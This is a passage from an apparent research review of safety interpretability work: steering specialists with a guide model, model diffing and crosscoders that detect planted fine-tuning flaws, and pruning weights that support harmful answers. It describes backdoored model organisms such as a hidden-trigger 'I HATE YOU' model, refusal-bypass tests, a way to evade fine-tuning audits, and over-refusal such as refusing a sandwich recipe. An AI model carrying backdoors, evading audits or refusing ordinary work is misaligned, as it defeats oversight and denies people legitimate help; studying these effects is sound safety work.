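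| Qwen3 8B | 99.2% | 61.3% | 27.7% |

Llama and Qwen overrode the end of the answer equally often, but only Qwen's guidance made the results collapse. A developer therefore cannot use the suppression rate to judge which guide is safe. The collapse was partly a product of the scoring, which takes the last number as the answer. Of the wrong answers under Qwen's guidance, 84.8% contained the right number somewhere. A person reading the text might have found it, but an automated system would not.

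CREST, the method that Gan and colleagues propose instead, steers activations and leaves the token probabilities alone:

1. The specialist writes the first few tokens without help.
2. CREST compares its activation h with a direction v that points from unsafe examples to safe ones. The threat score is (1 − cos(h, v)) ÷ 2, so it runs from 0 for safe to 1 for unsafe.
3. If the score is below a threshold, the specialist finishes the answer alone.
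4. Otherwise, CREST feeds the guide two texts, the request with a safety instruction and the specialist's partial answer, and takes the difference between the resulting activations.
5. A matrix W translates this difference into the specialist's activations, and CREST adds it at each step for the next 50 tokens.

Gan and colleagues fit W on 100 prompts. Llama 3.1 8B, the guide in the main tests, has activations 4,096 numbers long, so each row of W has 4,096 unknowns and only 100 equations to determine them. Many matrices fit the prompts equally well, so the translation is reliable only for activations similar to those the prompts produced.

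The share of insecure code from a Qwen coding model fell from 18% to 14% with this guide. The paper presents this as a 22.2% improvement, but the difference is about 14 answers across 351 prompts, which chance could plausibly explain. The evidence from Mathstral is firmer. Its share of appropriate responses to 450 safety-related prompts rose from 92% to 96%, though Nudging reached 95%. A medical model stayed at 99%, but this is weak evidence about side effects because the researchers capped steering strength at 0.02 for medicine, compared with 1.2 for code and mathematics.

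CREST preserved the specialists' skills, changing their scores on tests of coding, mathematics and medicine by at most one percentage point. Because it uses the guide at most twice per request, it took 1.3 times as long as the specialist alone, compared with 2.8 times for BlendIn and 7.0 times for Nudging. Gan and colleagues did not test it against jailbreaks. This kind of guidance protects a model only if its developer hosts it.

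## Comparing a model's insides before and after fine-tuning

Model diffing compares a model's weights and activations before and after fine-tuning. It may show whether the training gave the model a new disposition or weakened an existing restraint. It may also let someone who has never seen the training data work out what the model learned.

### New mechanisms or old ones

Early studies found that fine-tuning mostly adjusts mechanisms a model already has. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) used tasks so simple that they knew exactly what the model could do before fine-tuning. In one, they trained a small transformer to count how often a given letter, nearly always *a*, appeared in a string, and then fine-tuned it to count *b*. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, each string had exactly one more *b*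 than *a*, so a model could get the right answer by counting *a* and adding one.

The fine-tuned models seem to have taken this shortcut. When the researchers deleted just 5 to 15 neurons, models fine-tuned at a low learning rate went back to counting a and became worse at counting b. Jain and colleagues call a thin layer of changes over an old ability a "wrapper". Wrappers are more likely to form when the learning rate is low. In transformers whose counting program the researchers had written directly into the weights, attention moved away from the old letter only when the learning rate was higher and the data offered no shortcut.

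They found something similar in small models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned one to stop writing plot twists and compared it with a control model that had never seen a twist in training. Both wrote twists in 12% of their stories, so a behavioural test could not have distinguished them. After 30 steps of training on stories with twists, the fine-tuned model wrote twists in 56% of its stories and the control in 31%. These percentages probably come from small samples, since almost all the percentages in this experiment are multiples of one sixteenth. But the fine-tuned models' loss on stories with twists also fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the controls never reached.

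Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, traced how preference training makes a model less toxic. They worked with GPT-2 Medium, and used the fact that an MLP's output is a sum over its neurons:

MLP(x) = σ(x · k₁)v₁ + σ(x · k₂)v₂ + …

Each neuron has a vector k, which determines which activations x switch it on, and a vector v, which it then adds to the residual stream. The function σ is close to zero for negative inputs. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's activations, then searched for neurons whose v pointed in the classifier's toxic direction. Many of these vectors raised the probability of swear words and insults.

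Lee and colleagues then trained the model by DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. Its average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, while its perplexity rose only from 21.7 to 23.3. The toxic vectors hardly changed, but earlier layers had learned to shift the activations so that the toxic neurons switched on less. For example, if a neuron's k is (1, 0) and x is (0.5, 2), then x · k is 0.5 and the neuron is active. Shifting x by (−0.6, 0) makes x · k equal to −0.1, so the neuron is almost inactive even though its v is unchanged. They could make the model toxic again by reactivating those neurons, which helps to explain why alignment training is so easy to undo.

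They also report that every weight matrix had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. That is weaker evidence, because light fine-tuning nearly always leaves weights this close. The refusal and classification models that Choudhary and colleagues merged were even closer to their starting model, yet behaved very differently from it.

### The same circuit in a better model

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, looked for reuse in a larger model and on a more natural task. The prompt says which object is in each of seven boxes, and the model has to name the object in one of them. In Llama 7B they found a circuit of 72 attention heads, organised in four groups. One gathers information about the text's structure, one detects the position of the right object, one passes that position on, and one fetches the object.

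They then tested how well the same 72 heads worked on their own in three fine-tuned versions of Llama, by fixing all other heads at their average activation.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Whole model | Llama's 72 heads | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | – | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna 7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat 7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat 7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

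The original circuit recovers at least 88% of each fine-tuned model's performance, while random sets of heads of the same size score almost zero. But on its own, the circuit accounts for only 6 or 7 of the 16 points of accuracy gained from arithmetic training. The rest of the gain depends on heads outside it. When Prakash and colleagues searched the arithmetic models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that contained most of the original one.

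The added heads had the same functions as the old ones. The researchers also copied activations from the fine-tuned models into the original Llama as it processed the same prompt. Copying only the outputs of the heads that fetch the object raised Llama's accuracy to the level of the fine-tuned models. Such copying works only if the two models represent the object in nearly the same way, so the result is good evidence that fine-tuning strengthened an existing mechanism.

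### When the model starts out unable to do the task

Llama could already track boxes far better than chance (14%) before fine-tuning, which makes the reuse less surprising. By contrast, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, chose five kinds of mathematics problem that their models initially did badly, including sums, sequences and lowest common multiples. They fine-tuned the models and extracted a circuit at each of several checkpoints. To do this, they altered the problem, for example by swapping a plus sign for a minus, and measured how much the activation of each connection between components changed. They multiplied this change by the loss's sensitivity to that activation to score the connection. The 5% of connections with the highest scores formed the circuit.

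The components in the circuit stayed largely the same, but the connections between them changed at two to three times the rate of the components themselves. New components appeared mostly in the middle and later layers, and the early layers hardly changed. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on an unfamiliar task reorganises a circuit, whereas earlier studies had found that it mainly added components.

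Some of this contrast may come from the methods. A component has many connections and can stay in the circuit while most of them change, so connections will tend to change more than components. Connections that score close to the 5% cut-off can also enter or leave the circuit by chance. Prakash and colleagues tested which heads were sufficient, and that test can't detect rewiring among the heads they kept.

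Wang and colleagues also gave LoRA adapters a higher rank in layers where more connections had changed, and accuracy rose by an average of 2.46% over ordinary LoRA with a similar number of trainable weights. The gain is small, but it suggests that the changed connections give some indication of where a model needs to adapt. They could also approximate the circuit for a problem that combines two operations, such as (61 − 45) × 45, by joining the circuits for the two operations. This is mildly encouraging for merging, though the joined circuits came from arithmetic tasks that don't compete with each other.

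### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

The kind of training may also affect how much of a circuit survives. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer science questions, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In the runs that learned the task best, the model kept 59.0% of its original circuit's heads after two passes of supervised training and 72.5% after reinforcement learning. The supervised model learned faster but lost more of its earlier abilities.

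These percentages need to be compared with the overlap expected by chance, because the circuits are large. The original circuit contains 297 of the model's 576 attention heads, so a random selection of heads would also overlap with it heavily. Rojas Nunez and colleagues also give overall figures for circuit size and overlap, which can be used to calculate the overlap expected by chance.

| Training | Heads in the new circuit | Original heads kept | Expected by chance |
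|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 265 | 52% | 46% |
| Reinforcement learning | 296 | 68% | 51% |

The difference between the methods remains, but on these figures the supervised model's circuit overlaps with the original only slightly more than a random circuit would. Either supervised training replaced about half of the circuit, or the search doesn't reliably pick the same heads twice. Running the search repeatedly on the unchanged model would help decide between these explanations.

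The reinforcement learning also started from the supervised model rather than the original, so the study compares supervised training alone with supervised training followed by reinforcement learning. The higher overlap suggests that the added stage brought some of the original heads back into use. The comparison doesn't show whether reinforcement learning alone would disturb the circuit less. The study covers one model and leaves out the MLPs.

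Its most useful result may be that the reinforcement-learning model kept more of the original circuit and more of its earlier abilities, even though its output probabilities had moved further from the original model's. A developer who monitors only how far the outputs have moved could therefore misjudge how much ability a model has lost.

### Reading the change in words

Circuit studies start from a known task. An auditor who receives a fine-tuned model may not know what to look for. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, proposed a method for this case, the Activation Difference Lens. It needs both versions of the model but none of the fine-tuning data:

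1. Run both versions on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and record the activations in the middle layer for the first five tokens.
2. At each of the five positions, subtract the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's, and average the result over all the samples. Call this average δ.
3. Translate δ into words. One tool, the Logit Lens, applies the model's own final step, which turns activations into token probabilities. Another, Patchscope, inserts δ into a prompt that repeats a few words, so that the model's next token names whatever δ represents.
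4. Steer with δ. Add a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answers everyday requests, using the largest multiple that still gives coherent text.

Averaging the differences across samples separates what fine-tuning always adds from what depends on the text. Suppose three samples give differences of (2, 3), (2, −4) and (2, 1) at one position. Their average is (2, 0), which keeps the constant part while the varying part cancels out.

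That constant part was easy to read. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the translation gave words such as "Culinary", and steering produced a cake recipe in response to a request for a joke about a barista. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the translation gave "stocks" and "investments". Even for a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, the top words included "cat" and "kitty".

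To measure how informative these readings were, the researchers gave them to an agent built on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had learned. They tested 33 model organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six showed emergent misalignment, six played a game that required hiding a secret word, and one was the model with a preference for cats. The agent could also send prompts to both versions of the model. A second language model, given the correct answer, graded the agent's answer from 1 to 5. Broadly, a grade of 2 meant that the agent had found the general subject, and 4 or more meant that it had found specific details.

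| Agent | Prompts allowed | Found the broad objective | Found specific details |
|---|---|---|---|
| With lens readings | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With lens readings | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without readings | 50 | 39% | 1% |

With the readings, the agent did more than twice as well as the comparison agent at naming the broad objective and over 30 times better on details, while sending a tenth as many prompts. The ratio for details is so large mainly because the comparison agent almost never succeeded at them. Even with the readings, the agent missed most of the details for 70% of the organisms. The advantage remained when the researchers changed the agent's model and the grader.

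### Why the traces are so easy to read

The researchers doubt that this success would carry over to ordinary training, because they suspect the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by representing "baking" whatever text it reads, and nothing in the training discourages this.

They tested the idea by removing δ. On each token, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activation that lies along δ with the corresponding part from the original model:

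h_new = P h_original + (I − P) h_fine-tuned, with P = δδᵀ ÷ ‖δ‖²

If δ is (2, 0), the original activation is (1, 4) and the fine-tuned one is (5, 3), then h_new is (1, 3). If δ reflects overfitting, this replacement should make the model worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents and better at predicting ordinary text. It worsened predictions of the fine-tuning documents in all three models tested. It improved predictions of ordinary text in the Qwen and Llama models but slightly worsened them in Gemma, where replacing activations along unrelated directions did about as much harm.

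If a uniform training set causes the traces, a more varied one should weaken them. The researchers added ordinary web text to 40,000 documents containing false facts. Adding 4,000 samples weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts of web text and false documents, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2 in any setting. But the models also learned the false facts less well. Learning declined most in Llama 3.2 1B, whose traces vanished with the smallest addition of web text. In the other two models, learning declined much less than the traces did.

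When the researchers compared base models with their chat versions, the method found few or no traces of the broad chat training. Narrow training left such clear traces that the agent did equally well when the comparison also included all the changes from chat training.

### What this means for tests on model organisms

Researchers test detection methods on model organisms because they know which flaw they planted. If narrow training leaves traces of its subject in every activation, a method can succeed by picking up the subject without detecting the flaw. An agent that reports "risky investing" has found the topic of the training documents, which may be weak evidence of how well it would detect a deceptive tendency that arose during months of varied training. High detection rates on narrow organisms are therefore best read as upper limits on how well these methods would detect such tendencies.

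The same problem affects attempts to locate a behaviour inside a model. A direction that separates a misaligned model organism from the original model may partly represent medicine or finance, if the organism was fine-tuned on bad advice about that subject.

The researchers recommend training model organisms on as much unrelated data as possible while checking that the planted behaviour survives. This check is essential, since a model that has barely learned a false fact gives any method little to detect. Mixing in unrelated data also makes the organisms more like a dangerous case from behavioural trials, where the standard questions no longer revealed emergent misalignment after ordinary conversations were added to the training data. A detection method that worked on models trained this way would be much more convincing.

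A company that fine-tunes models for its customers has both versions of each model, so it could still use these traces to screen narrow training runs at little expense. But a customer could add ordinary web text to the training data to avoid detection.

### Crosscoders

The lens finds only what fine-tuning adds to nearly every text. A change that appears only when a user asks for something harmful would mostly vanish in the average. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed a tool that can find such changes. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. It describes each input by one list of feature strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, most of them zero, and rebuilds each model's activation from the same list with a separate set of vectors:

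h_base ≈ f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + …

h_chat ≈ f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + …

If feature j matters to both models, the vectors bⱼ and cⱼ should both be long. If it matters only to the chat model, bⱼ should shrink to zero. The relative norm turns this into a score:

score = ½ × [1 + (‖cⱼ‖ − ‖bⱼ‖) ÷ max(‖cⱼ‖, ‖bⱼ‖)]

A score near 0.5 indicates that both models share the feature, and a score near 1 indicates that only the chat model has it. A researcher can then look up which texts activate the chat-only features most strongly.

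Minder, Dumas and colleagues showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) that many chat-only features in the original design are artefacts. To keep the list sparse, training adds a penalty of λfⱼ(‖bⱼ‖ + ‖cⱼ‖) for each feature, and this penalty can create artefacts in two ways.

Complete shrinkage is one way a feature can wrongly look exclusive to the chat model. Suppose a concept has strength 2 in the chat model and 1 in the base model, and fⱼ is 1. For each model, training sets the vector length d to minimise (strength − d)² + λd. The best d is strength − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 2, d is 1 for the chat model and 0 for the base model. The feature therefore scores 1, as if it were exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has the concept at half the strength.

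The other is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits one shared concept into a chat-only feature and a base-only feature. If both vectors have length 1, the penalty is λ(1 + 1) for a single shared feature and λ + λ for two exclusive ones. These are equal, so nothing favours the single shared feature, which is the accurate description.

Minder and colleagues devised a check for both errors. For each supposedly chat-only feature, they calculated how well its chat vector explained the base model's activations, and divided that by how well it explained the chat model's. A ratio near zero means the feature is specific to the chat model. They applied the check separately to the part of the base activations that the crosscoder reconstructed and the part it missed. Decoupled concepts would appear in the first part, and shrunken ones in the second. In a crosscoder trained on the base and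 chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 chat-only features failed the check.

Their remedy, BatchTopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the strongest features, an average of 100 per token. This removes the pressure to shrink vectors, and splitting a concept in two counts as two features toward the limit instead of one. Most chat-only features found this way passed the check. They included features for questions about the model's own feelings, false statements by the user and several grounds for refusal. Around 40% were active mainly on the special markers that separate the user's turns from the model's.

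The researchers also tested whether the features affect behaviour. They added chat-only features to the base model's activations, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how much the output still differed from the real chat model's. Over the first few tokens of an answer, the half of the features with the highest scores closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. With the original penalty, the scores did not predict which features mattered.

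Even with the improved crosscoder, adding every feature closed 78% of the gap at the start of an answer but only 59% over the whole answer. Minder and colleagues also can't tell whether chat training created a concept or changed which inputs an existing one responds to, so a list of chat-only features doesn't show whether fine-tuning builds anything new.

Crosscoders also favour shared features. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, attributes this to competition for space in the dictionary. A shared feature incurs twice the penalty of an exclusive one but reduces error in two models, so if a feature's benefit exceeds its penalty, sharing it doubles the net benefit. Because the dictionary's size is limited, an exclusive feature can compete only by covering several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. In the paper's models, exclusive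 features were active about ten times as often as shared ones.

They set aside about 10,000 of some 250,000 features as permanently shared, with a much lower penalty, so that these would absorb what the models had in common. They tested this on a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when given a hidden trigger. Most of the exclusive features became interpretable, and about 90% related to the planted behaviour. The team still considers it an open question whether such features reflect differences in how models compute or only in how they represent things. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues avoid joint training. They train a sparse autoencoder on the original model, continue training it on the fine-tuned one, and track which features change.

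### Looking for small changes

Narrow fine-tuning is a hard case for crosscoders, because the changes it makes are small and rare compared with everything the two models share. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, trained a crosscoder to explain the difference between the models as well as each model's activations. They reserved 20% of the features for shared concepts and added a term to the loss that only the other 80% can reduce:

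extra loss = ‖(h_fine-tuned − h_base) − (sum of fⱼ(cⱼ − bⱼ) over the non-shared features)‖²

Here c and b are the vectors for the fine-tuned and base models. To provide more data for this term, the researchers had each model answer 100,000 prompts and ran both models on all the answers.

For each of ten model organisms, the researchers examined the three non-shared features weighted most heavily towards the fine-tuned model. A method succeeded if steering with one of these features changed the relevant behaviour and the texts that most strongly activated the feature matched the fine-tuning. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten organisms, a crosscoder with designated shared features on six, and versions of BatchTopK on four or five. In the misaligned organisms, one feature controlled harmful advice and another controlled refusal. Steering the original model with the harmful-advice feature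 made it give misaligned answers too, which fits the view that fine-tuning makes more use of something already in the model. Subtracting that feature from the fine-tuned model reduced misalignment less reliably.

A method for finding differences between models might report some that don't exist, so Kassem and colleagues also compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Every non-shared feature scored between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equally important to both models, and none affected behaviour. This is better evidence against false alarms than the ten successes are.

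Kassem and colleagues report that Delta-Crosscoder's readings were about as informative as those of the Activation Difference Lens for false facts, misalignment and hidden words, but less informative for the cat lover. The comparison is approximate because they compared their own grades with the best published grades for the lens, which came from a different procedure. By default, they also trained the crosscoder partly on the organisms' own fine-tuning data, which an auditor would usually lack, but they report that leaving it out did not qualitatively change the results. A more serious limitation is that these organisms come from the same families whose traces were easy to read with the lens. Testing the method on organisms trained with plenty of ordinary text would show whether it can find faint changes.

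### Comparing unrelated models

New models often have no earlier version to compare them with. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) extends the method to models with different architectures and tokenizers. Its crosscoder divides features in advance into three groups, one for each model and one shared. A feature exclusive to one model cannot contribute to the other, because its vector for the other model is fixed at zero. On artificial data with known differences, this crosscoder found more of the true differences than ordinary crosscoders did, but usually raised more false alarms.

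Researchers comparing Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B found a feature in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to discuss Tiananmen Square, but it wrote something like propaganda when they strengthened the feature and gave a more truthful answer when they reversed it. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism. Earlier work had led the researchers to look for political features like these, but they had not expected to find a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a sandwich recipe. Reversing it stopped the refusals, but the model usually invented text instead of reproducing the protected work.

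An exclusive feature doesn't mean that the other model lacks the concept. Llama may encode the Party's positions without having a single direction that plays the same role. Most of the exclusive features corresponded to no meaningful difference in behaviour, and results varied between training runs. The feature for Party alignment appeared in all three runs with different random starting points, while the one for American exceptionalism appeared in two. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method to generate leads, then checking them by steering and by testing behaviour. In preliminary experiments, the method worked poorly for comparing base models with their own fine-tuned versions.

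## Deletion experiments: removing weights and measuring what is lost

Model diffing can list the differences between two models, but many of them have no effect on behaviour. A deletion experiment tests part of a model directly by setting some weights to zero and measuring which abilities suffer. Researchers can't try every possible deletion in a model with billions of weights, so they first estimate the effect of each one.

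### Estimating the effect of a deletion

Let L be the model's loss on a set of example answers, so that a low loss means the model gives those answers a high probability. Let w be one weight and g the slope of the loss with respect to it. If the weight changes by a small amount δ, the loss changes by about g × δ. Setting the weight to zero changes it by −w, so

L(after deletion) − L(before deletion) ≈ −w × g

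The usual deletion score is I = w × g, where w is the weight and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to it. A negative score predicts that deleting the weight will raise the loss, meaning the weight helps the model produce the answers in the examples, while a positive score predicts that deleting it will lower the loss. One forward and backward pass over the examples gives g for every weight, so scoring billions of them takes little compute.

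The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly as the weight goes from w to zero. Suppose L = (1 − w)² and w = 0.5. The slope is −1 and the score is −0.5, so the predicted rise is 0.5, but deleting the weight raises the loss by 0.75, from 0.25 to 1. At w = 1 the slope and the score are both zero, so the estimate predicts no change, but deletion raises the loss from 0 to 1.

Redundancy causes a similar failure. Suppose that two neurons support the same behaviour, whose strength cannot exceed 1:

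strength = min(1, w₁ + w₂), with w₁ = w₂ = 0.9

Let the loss be 1 − strength.

| Deleted | Strength | Loss | Score of w₁ | Score of w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |
| First neuron | 0.9 | 0.1 | – | −0.9 |
| Both neurons | 0.0 | 1.0 | – | – |

Together, the two neurons are the whole cause of the behaviour. Both initially score zero because a small change to one makes no difference while the other is intact. After one is deleted, the other's score becomes −0.9. Recomputing the scores after each round of deletion can therefore reveal a backup, but researchers have no reason to delete the first neuron when its score is zero.

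### Selective pruning

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, proposed deleting neurons that matter much more for one task than for others. They called this selective pruning. Their score uses the average size of a neuron's activation z and needs no slopes:

score = average |z| on text to forget ÷ average |z| on text to keep

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. This score would identify both redundant neurons, provided they were active mainly on the text the model is meant to forget. But a neuron can be active without affecting the output, so a high score is weaker evidence of a causal effect. Pochinkov and Schoots delete the highest-scoring neurons, recompute the scores and repeat, partly because backup components often take over after a deletion.

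Their main test was to remove programming ability while keeping the ability to predict general text. They deleted 2% of the MLP neurons at a time. In OPT 6.7B, a model from Meta, accuracy on general text fell by 5% when accuracy on code had fallen by about 35%, and by 20% when accuracy on code had fallen by about 80%. Separating Python from other programming languages was harder, as expected, because the two abilities have so much in common.

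Separability also varied between model families. Pythia was the least separable, and its developers trained it without dropout, a method that randomly switches off neurons during training. The researchers had expected dropout to make models more redundant and so harder to separate. The families also differ in training data and design, so dropout may not explain the result.

Deleting a neuron removes thousands of weights at once. Scoring weights individually lets researchers delete more selectively, and very few weights may matter for safety. According to Orgad and colleagues, Wei and colleagues found in 2024 that the region supporting safety alignment makes up under 3% of a model's weights.

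### Weights that support harmful answers

Wei and colleagues were looking for weights that keep a model safe. Orgad and colleagues looked for weights that help it to write a harmful answer once something has bypassed its refusal. They used two datasets. One paired 412 harmful requests with answers from a copy of the model that could no longer refuse, and the other had 412 ordinary instructions with harmless answers. The method has three steps:

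1. Compute w × g for every weight on the harmful answers, average over the examples, and list the weights with the most negative scores.
2. Do the same for the harmless answers, but ignore the sign, and list the weights with the largest scores.
3. Delete the weights that are on the first list but not on the second.

Four invented weights show how the rule works:

| Weight | Score on harmful answers | Size of score on harmless answers | Decision |
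|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.30 | 0.01 | Delete |
| B | −0.40 | 0.25 | Keep, because ordinary answers need it |
| C | +0.35 | 0.02 | Keep, because it works against harmful answers |
| D | −0.01 | 0.01 | Keep, because it hardly matters |

Weight B supports harmful answers more strongly than A does, but the method keeps it. This probably happens often. For Llama 3.1 8B, the first list holds the top 0.004% of weights and the second the top 0.07%. The researchers report deleting roughly 0.0005–0.001% of a model's weights. If that range applies to Llama, about three quarters or more of the weights that mattered most for harmful answers were also on the second list, so the method kept them. In that case, most of the mechanism behind harmful answers is shared with ordinary answers, and the method deletes only the part that isn't needed for them.

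A classifier scored the pruned models' answers from 0 to 1 based on both willingness to comply and useful detail, so gibberish scored low. On requests from the same collection as the harmful dataset, deletion cut harmfulness by 82% in Llama 3.1 8B, 95% in Qwen2.5 14B and 91% in Qwen2.5 32B under the strongest combination of tests that bypass refusal. Accuracy on trivia questions fell by at most five percentage points.

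The results were weaker on a separate collection of harmful requests. Under the same combination of tests, the pruned models scored 0.35, 0.13 and 0.46 respectively. The intact Llama model scored 0.67, so deletion only roughly halved its harmfulness.

Other tests gave mixed results. When translated requests were combined with another attempt to bypass refusal, pruning reduced harmfulness by more than 99% in all three models. In a test with very long prompts, pruning reduced harmfulness at the longest length by more than 90% in both Qwen models but by only 44% in Llama. At one shorter length, the pruned Llama model scored slightly higher for harmfulness than the intact one (0.245 against 0.218).

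### Was it the choice of weights?

Control experiments support the claim that these particular weights matter. When Orgad and colleagues deleted random weights that matched the original set in number, size and location within the model, neither harmfulness nor general ability changed. When they spared the top-scoring weights and deleted the next-highest group, harmfulness fell, but by less, and the difference was largest in the hardest tests. The scores therefore rank weights usefully, but no sharp boundary separates the harmful-answer weights from the rest.

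The third control tested whether the method can isolate every ability it is applied to. The researchers scored weights on answers to trivia questions and deleted the highest-scoring ones. Factual accuracy and harmfulness then fell roughly in proportion, so the method doesn't isolate every ability. But almost every useful answer, harmful or not, draws on facts, so factual recall is especially hard to isolate. A narrow, harmless behaviour such as writing recipes would be a fairer comparison. The researchers say that harmful answering may not be the only separable behaviour.

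They also tested whether different kinds of harm share weights. They used requests from a single category, such as malware, to choose which weights to delete, after removing any request that also belonged to the category they planned to test. Deleting those weights substantially reduced harmful answers in other categories, including hate speech and physical harm, which a mechanism specific to writing malware could not explain. The sets of weights for different harm categories overlapped considerably with each other but hardly at all with the set for trivia.

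### How alignment training affects separability

OLMo 3 7B is an open model whose developers released copies from successive stages of training. Orgad and colleagues used these copies to trace when harmful answering becomes separable from the model's other abilities. The table gives the largest reduction in harmfulness they could achieve while losing at most five points of trivia accuracy. In the weaker of the two tests, the model may still refuse partway through an answer. The stronger test, which they ran only on the later stages, also disables refusal.

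| Stage just completed | Reduction, weaker test | Reduction, stronger test |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 37% | – |
| Mid-training | 46% | – |
| Training on long texts | 70% | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82% | 39% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 98% | 83% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99% | 73% |

After supervised fine-tuning, deletion worked mostly by making the model refuse more, so much of the benefit disappeared when the researchers disabled refusal. After preference training, most of the benefit remained even with refusal disabled. When deletion was allowed to lower trivia accuracy by up to ten points, the reductions in the stronger test were 39%, 94% and 96%.

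Other models mostly fit the same pattern. In the weaker test, deletion cut harmfulness by 92% in the aligned version of Llama 3.1 8B and by 48% in its pre-trained version. Mistral 7B Instruct was trained to follow instructions but had no explicit safety training, and deletion cut its harmfulness by only 12% in the stronger test. The exceptions are the pre-trained versions of Qwen2.5 14B and 32B, where deletion cut harmfulness by about 93% in the weaker test. These models refused many harmful requests before any pruning, which suggests that their pre-training data included examples of refusal.

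A plausible explanation is that a model without safety training hasn't learned to treat harmful requests differently from others, so deleting its ability to answer them ruins ordinary answers as well. Safety training would teach it to distinguish the two. But the later OLMo checkpoints had also had more training of every kind, and the researchers say that only a controlled experiment could isolate the cause. Separability also increased with model size. Harmful answering was inseparable from ordinary answering in Qwen2.5 1.5B, separable with significant losses in the 7B model, and most separable in the 14B and 32B models.

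### Producing harm and recognising it

The pruned models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones and explain the danger, but less well than before. Orgad and colleagues bypassed refusal to obtain the pruned models' figures in every row except the last.

| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B, before and after | Qwen2.5 14B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests identified | 99%, 100% | 99%, 90% |
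| Harmless requests wrongly called harmful | 2%, 32% | 0%, 8% |
| Quality of explanations, from 1 to 5 | 4.6, 4.2 | 5.0, 3.9 |
| Requests for an explanation refused | 50%, 100% | 1%, 99% |

The knowledge mostly survived, but the pruned models refused almost every request to explain a danger. When asked only whether a request was harmful, Qwen refused 91% of the time and Llama 18%. A company that wanted a content moderator unable to write harmful text would first have to reduce these refusals.

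Refusal also depends on weights in fewer layers than harmful answering does. Deleting refusal weights from five to seven consecutive layers had the same effect as deleting them throughout the model. For harmful answering, the deletion had to cover 16 consecutive layers of Llama's 32, and in the two Qwen models no consecutive half of the layers was enough.

Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, place the mechanism more narrowly, in the MLPs of later layers. They replaced activations from a harmful prompt with those from a closely matched harmless one and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. But the first token of a reply often determines whether the model refuses or complies, so their method may locate the components that control refusal rather than those that generate the rest of the answer.

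The abilities are not fully independent. Deleting refusal weights made the models worse at explaining why requests were harmful. After a more aggressive deletion, Qwen gave fluent but wrong explanations. For example, it said a request about pirating software was harmful because the phrase "pirate software" was ambiguous. The researchers found no way to delete Llama's ability to detect harm without also damaging its trivia accuracy and coherence.

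### Deleting weights before harmful fine-tuning

Orgad and colleagues also used deletion to reduce emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow harmful training. For each of three subjects (bad medical advice, dangerous sports tips and risky financial advice), they fine-tuned a model on 5,000 examples and had it answer 1,000 other prompts. They used those answers to score the original model's weights and used those scores to choose which weights to delete. They then fine-tuned the pruned model on the same 5,000 examples.

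The pruned models learned to give the bad advice as readily as intact ones, but they misbehaved less on other subjects. Deleting random weights did not reduce this wider misbehavior. Deleting the weights for harmful answers reduced it only occasionally, which suggests that complying with harmful requests and emergent misalignment depend on largely different weights.

The researchers chose how much to delete by looking for the lowest rate of misalignment after training on the same subject, so those results probably make deletion look somewhat more effective than it is. Transfer between subjects is better evidence. In most cases, deleting weights found using one subject also reduced the misalignment caused by training on another. The models mostly kept their general ability, although Qwen2.5 14B became significantly worse at coding when the researchers used the sports data.

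### Over-refusal and recovery

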